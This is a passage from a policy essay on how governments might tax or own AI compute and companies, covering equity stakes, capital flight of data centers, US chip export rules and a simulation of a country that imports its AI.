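This objection is fair, but taxes create a similar conflict. A government that takes 21 percent of corporate profits already gains when AI companies do well. It can also influence them without owning shares. Lau and colleagues report that Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive in November after Trump lobbied it directly. The same day, Trump said he would have loved to take a stake in Nvidia, whose exports his administration controls, according to International Business Times UK's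 *Trump Floats US Government Stake in NVIDIA* (2026).

Still, a company can resist more easily if the government isn't already a shareholder. In July, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick asked a battery start-up, Pure Lithium, for a 51 percent stake, according to a Reuters report summarized in the Cato Institute's *The Battery Startup That Turned Down Secretary Lutnick's Federal Takeover Attempt*. The company offered 9.9 percent and refused when Lutnick's department insisted on 51. Under Sanders's plan, the largest AI companies could not have refused.

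The government is also becoming a shareholder without any of the safeguards in Sanders's bill. It has taken stakes in 41 companies during Trump's second term, according to a Cato count cited in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. Tad DeHaven of Cato says Congress did not approve them. The largest stake is in the chipmaker Intel, whose shares rose by nearly 400 percent in less than a year. That was a good deal for taxpayers, though other chip stocks rose too, and the government will be tempted to take more stakes as a result.

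### What could limit the government's power?

The simplest safeguard is to give the government shares without votes. It would receive the income but couldn't choose directors or block decisions. The regulator would still want the shares to do well, and founders such as Mark Zuckerberg would keep control of their companies. Non-voting shares therefore remove the new danger in step 7 but don't reduce the existing one.

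Another option is to keep the votes but make the people who cast them more independent of politicians. Sanders's commissioners would serve for five years, couldn't own shares in AI companies and would have to publish their votes. No more than four could belong to one party. The president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance, but that protection may be weak. In 2025 the Supreme Court let Trump dismiss similarly protected members of other independent agencies while their lawsuits continued.

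Direct accounts would keep the government from voting the public's shares. To stop fund managers from voting them instead, the law could let account holders assign their votes to an organization they trusted, such as a union or a consumer group, and switch organizations whenever they liked. Several large organizations could then check each other's power, although many people would probably never choose one.

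Norway's record is the most encouraging. Its oil fund can hold at most 10 percent of the votes in any one company and invests only abroad, so the Norwegian government rarely regulates the companies the fund owns shares in. An American AI fund couldn't copy this, because most of the leading AI companies are American. But Norway also owns 67 percent of Equinor, its largest oil company, and regulates it too. Equinor has operated for decades without becoming a tool of whichever party was in power. This suggests that a state can be both owner and regulator if its institutions are good, but Norway had those institutions before it found oil.

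Norway and Alaska also built their funds from resources that their governments already owned or controlled, as DeHaven points out in Leddy, *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*. Sanders would take shares that belong to other people. He argues that AI companies built their models from humanity's books, art and conversations. That is a reasonable argument for sharing the profits from AI models, but a weaker one for taking half of a company that makes robots. Huddleston and DeHaven cite the legal scholar Ilya Somin, who thinks the plan would violate the constitutional ban on taking property without compensation. The state could avoid much of this problem by collecting the tax in cash and buying shares at the market price, but it would take longer to build a large stake.

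Alaska shows that a large public fund doesn't guarantee residents a steady payment. Its Permanent Fund held $91.2 billion at the end of May 2026 (Universal Asset Owners, *The State Buys In*), or more than $120,000 per resident. The annual dividend was $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025. The state used to calculate the dividend by a formula, but in 2016 oil revenue collapsed and the governor vetoed about half of the money. Alaska's supreme court ruled the next year that residents had no right to the formula amount, and the legislature has set the dividend every year since.

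Alaska's constitution protects the fund's principal but not the dividend, even though almost every voter in the state receives one. A national fund that let Congress set its payments would have the same weakness. Direct accounts would be safer, because a legislature that wanted the money would have to take property from its owners instead of reducing a payment.

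## Can one country act alone?

A tax or a cap works only on owners the government can reach. If one country taxes compute heavily, owners can build their next data centers abroad, and the country may end up with less compute and little revenue.

Governments already face this problem with other kinds of capital. People care much more about where they live than about where their investments are, so taxes on capital drive it abroad faster than taxes on wages drive workers abroad. Trammell and Patel think this is probably the main reason governments tax income from capital at lower rates than wages, and they expect full automation to make capital even harder to tax.

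### How capital would leave

An owner can't easily move a data center, but can stop adding to it and build the next one abroad. In Trammell and Patel's example, an investor has the same amount of capital in two countries, and one of them raises its taxes. The investor leaves the existing capital where it is and puts all new investment in the other country. Suppose there is 100 in each country to begin with, and ignore the taxes themselves:

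- If capital earns 5 percent a year and the investor reinvests everything, the total grows from 200 to 300 in a little over eight years. The high-tax country still has 100, so the low-tax country now has twice as much. Trammell and Patel round this to about a decade.
- If capital earns 100 percent a year, the total reaches 400 after one year. The low-tax country then has 300, so it passes the two-to-one mark before the year is over.

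This arithmetic leaves out wear and obsolescence, which for compute matter about as much as growth does. Albrecht thought the most advanced AI hardware could plausibly lose 30 percent of its value a year. At that rate, 70 of the high-tax country's 100 would be left after one year. If capital still earned 5 percent after replacement costs, the two countries' total would be 210, and the low-tax country would have the other 140. Compute could therefore move in a year even without explosive growth.

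Owners are also less mobile today because most production needs workers, especially skilled ones. Trammell and Patel point out that robot factories could go anywhere, including places where hardly anyone lives. They add that new technology might let owners put capital in international waters or in space, outside every country's jurisdiction.

A government could instead tax its own residents and companies on everything they own, wherever it is. A company couldn't avoid this tax by building abroad, but it could by moving its headquarters or renting from a foreign owner. A tax on land and other natural resources wouldn't cause capital flight, since nobody can take land abroad. But it can't raise more than those resources earn, which is only about 5 percent of the world's income.

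Other countries could punish a tax haven. They would lose little by doing so today, because a haven has few workers, which keeps its real economy small. Under full automation, having few workers might no longer keep it small. Suppose a haven starts with 1 percent of the world's capital and doubles it every year, while capital elsewhere grows by 10 percent a year. After eight years, the haven would have more capital than the rest of the world combined. If the haven's capital grew by 20 percent a year instead, overtaking the rest of the world would take more than 50 years.

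Trammell and Patel warn that a country growing this way could become strong enough to threaten anyone who tried to sanction it. But they have a "tenuous hope" that AI will help governments monitor each other and make promises they can't break.

### What ties compute down now

The haven in this example would need enormous numbers of chips, and today it couldn't get them. A few companies make the essential parts and have sold much of their output years ahead. The short life of chips lets owners leave a high-tax country quickly, but it also means that a haven, like any other country, would soon have very little of the world's compute if it couldn't buy new chips.

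The need for electricity also limits owners, but it doesn't tie them to one country. Companies and developers are planning more than 200 data centers in Canada, almost 80 percent of them in energy-rich Alberta, according to CityNews' *Provinces waiting to see if Trump follows through on data centre tax* (2026). Trammell and Patel note that American companies build in the Gulf states for the oil, not the workers. So companies already choose sites roughly as the argument about automation predicts, and places with spare power can compete for them with low taxes.

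Some compute has to be near its users. Tom's Hardware's *Trump wants to ban US companies from building overseas data centers* explains that some governments require data to stay in the country and that distance slows responses. Both make it harder to serve a large market from a remote haven, but a model can be trained far from its customers.

Security is another reason not to build in a haven. A company has to trust the local government not to seize the building or copy the model, and a haven with weak courts would have trouble earning that trust. But a company could move from one rich country with reliable courts to another without taking much of this risk.

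### Following rented chips across borders

US export controls provide the best evidence of how compute moves when a government restricts it. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced chips after the United States limited sales to China, as data centers in those four countries rented the chips to Chinese companies. Within a few years, companies that had stayed in China were using chips located in other countries.

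The US Commerce Department's rule of November 2026 tries to stop this by following the chips after their sale:

1. A supplier needs a license if it knows that a data center, anywhere in the world, will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company based in China, Macau or another restricted country. The limit equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).
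2. The supplier has to ask who the data center's customers are. If the data center won't provide the information, the government presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use, as the law firm Katten explains in *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).
3. Chips already installed abroad can come under the rule if their use changes. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that data centers already serving restricted companies above the limit have 90 days to get a license.
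4. Middlemen don't provide a way out, because the rule also covers renting chips to someone who trains or supplies models for a restricted company.

The rule also requires licenses for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. American companies there are exempt but must report monthly. Countries that tolerate evasion could face limits on their exports to the United States.

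The customer checks resemble the register of leases that a cap on control would need, and the rule adds a penalty that works outside US territory. The limit of 750 H100s is about one-fortieth of the 31,000 that could stay off the register under a 10 percent holding cap.

The rule may not survive in its present form. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department used to advise that export controls didn't cover renting out computing capacity, and that the department had supported a bill to give it power over such rentals. The House passed that bill in January 2026, but the Senate hasn't. The 90 days run until mid-February 2027, so there is no evidence yet of how well the rule works.

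### Trump's threat to tax data centers abroad

Four days after the department released the rule, Trump threatened to tax American companies that build data centers abroad. He said he hadn't yet told his own officials (Mollman 2026, *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*). He also said he wouldn't allow a planned data center in Finland, where Google intends to invest $15 billion (TechRadar, *'We're going to keep it all in this country'*).

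Little seems to have come of this. The White House's summary of the briefing gave no mechanism (The Vanguard USA, *Trump Says U.S. Firms Can't Build Data Centers Overseas*, 2026), and only Congress can impose a tax. As of November 24, Canadian provinces were still waiting for details. The Nova Scotia premier's office recalled that Trump had also called for a 100 percent tariff on foreign films, which was never imposed.

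American companies might avoid a tax on building data centers abroad by renting them instead. Anthropic has signed a 20-year lease on a planned $10 billion data center in Nova Scotia, which EverWind Fuels will build and own. A cap on ownership also misses companies that only rent.

A tax like this could still make other taxes easier to collect. Mark Daley, chief AI officer at Western University in Ontario, criticized the plan because companies that can't build abroad lose bargaining power with American utilities, states and communities. But a state that wants to tax these companies would benefit if they could no longer threaten to leave. The threat is credible now, since more than 500 American moratoriums on data centers give companies another reason to consider building abroad.

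### Could control of chips enforce a worldwide tax?

The governments that control the chip supply could require chip buyers to accept a tax or a cap. Suppose they required every large data center to pay at least 10 percent of its revenue in tax somewhere. A haven that charged no tax would get no new chips. If the world's stock of chips kept doubling every year, the haven's share would halve each year, so it couldn't outgrow the countries sanctioning it. As long as the haven couldn't make its own chips, this would largely answer Trammell and Patel's warning.

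The United States once came close to an international cap. Its AI Diffusion Rule, published in January 2025, would have required licenses worldwide, allocated chips by country and restricted where approved companies could put their compute, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. The Trump administration never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026. It was meant to control which countries got advanced AI, and it would not have stopped a few American companies from owning most of the chips.

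The US government would have most of the control over such a scheme, because its export rules cover many foreign-made products that contain American technology. But it couldn't run the scheme alone. Apricitas' *The Tariff Exemption Behind the AI Boom* found in 2025 that Americans did little of the manufacturing, and that the US was importing large computers at an annual rate of more than $235 billion. Taiwan makes the most advanced processors, South Korea makes much of the memory, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the smallest circuits. The Taiwanese, South Korean or Dutch government could therefore obstruct the scheme.

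Chip controls would help most if the US government itself wanted to tax compute and feared that owners would leave, but they would be nearly useless to countries that wanted to tax American owners against Washington's wishes. The global minimum tax on corporate profits shows that countries can coordinate on taxing capital, but that the most powerful one can still get an exception. In 2021, more than 130 countries agreed on a 15 percent rate for large multinationals and allowed other countries to collect the difference if one charged less. In January 2026, after American pressure, they agreed to exempt US-based companies from the main enforcement rules.

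The United States and its partners might also lose their control of the chip supply by the time capital becomes as mobile as Trammell and Patel expect. China makes its own AI chips, and a heavy charge on everyone else's would give buyers a reason to switch to them. Labor-replacing AI could help more countries build chip factories.

### Countries that own little compute

Most countries have few advanced chips to tax. Irwin and colleagues use two terms from a 2024 paper by Lehdonvirta and colleagues to describe this divide. The "Compute North" is the handful of rich countries that have priority access to AI chips and legal authority over them. The "Compute South" is the countries that have to rent chips from the North.

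Suppose people in Kenya spend $10 million a year on an AI service that runs on chips in Virginia. A 10 percent tax where the chips are located gives the United States $1 million and Kenya nothing. If the tax applies where people use the service, Kenya gets the $1 million. The company also can't avoid Kenya's tax by moving its chips to Canada. Irwin and colleagues prefer a tax at the point of sale for this reason.

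Kenya would collect the tax, but its own residents might end up paying it. If chips are scarce, the company can sell the same computing time elsewhere at full price, so it will serve Kenya only if Kenyan customers cover the tax. If chips are plentiful and the company charges a high price because its model is better than its competitors', it would probably accept a smaller profit to keep its Kenyan customers.

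If every country charges the same tax, however, the company has no untaxed customers to sell to and has to pay the tax out of its scarcity rent. So although Kenya could impose the tax alone, it would gain more if others did the same.

Powerful countries can also make a smaller one withdraw its tax. Irwin and colleagues list a veto by "AI superpowers" among the main objections to their plan. Canada had a tax on the revenue of large digital companies, most of them American. It abandoned the tax in June 2025, a day before the first payment was due, because Trump had broken off trade talks over it.

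### What if a foreign company owns the AI?

*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* tests several taxes in a country that imports its AI, with Britain as the main example. The simulation works as follows:

1. Robots gradually take over about 95 percent of the tasks in routine work, and AI takes over about 99 percent of the tasks in office work.
2. The foreign company that owns the AI charges a license fee of a quarter of the value produced in office work. That is about 13 percent of the country's output.
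3. The fee counts as a business cost, so the country's corporate tax misses it.
4. The foreign owner uses the fee to buy assets in the country.

| Policy | Revenue from capital, % of output | Foreign-owned capital |
|---|---|---|
| No special tax | 0.0 | 69% |
| 15% tax on income from robots | 1.5 | 64% |
| 10% levy on AI's earnings in the country | 3.7 | 51% |
| 30% tax on the license fee, paid out to citizens | 4.0 | 40% |
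| Robot tax, AI levy and all compute at home | 5.2 | 48% |

The license fee might also grow. If the foreign owner can raise its prices as the country comes to depend on its AI, the fee reaches about a quarter of output, and foreigners end up with 82 percent of the capital when nobody taxes it. If AI producers instead displace whole companies and capture a growing part of the country's output, the foreign share of capital reaches 95 percent. It reaches 99 percent if both happen.

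These high figures depend on the fourth step. The basic version has no trade in goods, so the owner can spend its income only on the country's assets. If the owner instead takes the whole fee home as goods, foreign ownership falls to zero, but output falls to roughly 70 percent of what it would have been because less money stays in the country to be invested. The actual outcome is probably somewhere between these two cases. If the owner responds to the taxes by offering less AI, output falls to about 78 percent of the untaxed level, although revenue as a share of output hardly changes. The 30 percent tax on license fees is also higher than most tax treaties allow.

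The location of the chips makes almost no difference to long-run revenue in the simulation. The levy raises 3.7 percent of output whether all the chips are at home or only a fifth are. This is because the simulation assumes that competition removes any unusual profit on hardware and leaves the surplus to the owner of the AI model. If chips stayed scarce, as step 4 of the argument requires, some of the surplus would go to the chips' owners, and it would matter more who could tax them.

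A country could also buy shares in the foreign companies that own compute, as Norway's oil fund does in many industries. It wouldn't need a treaty, and the dividends would offset some of its license fees. But Trammell and Patel expect that under full automation, each country's income per person would stay roughly proportional to the capital it started with. Poor countries would therefore have to buy shares before AI made them richer, and most have little money to invest.
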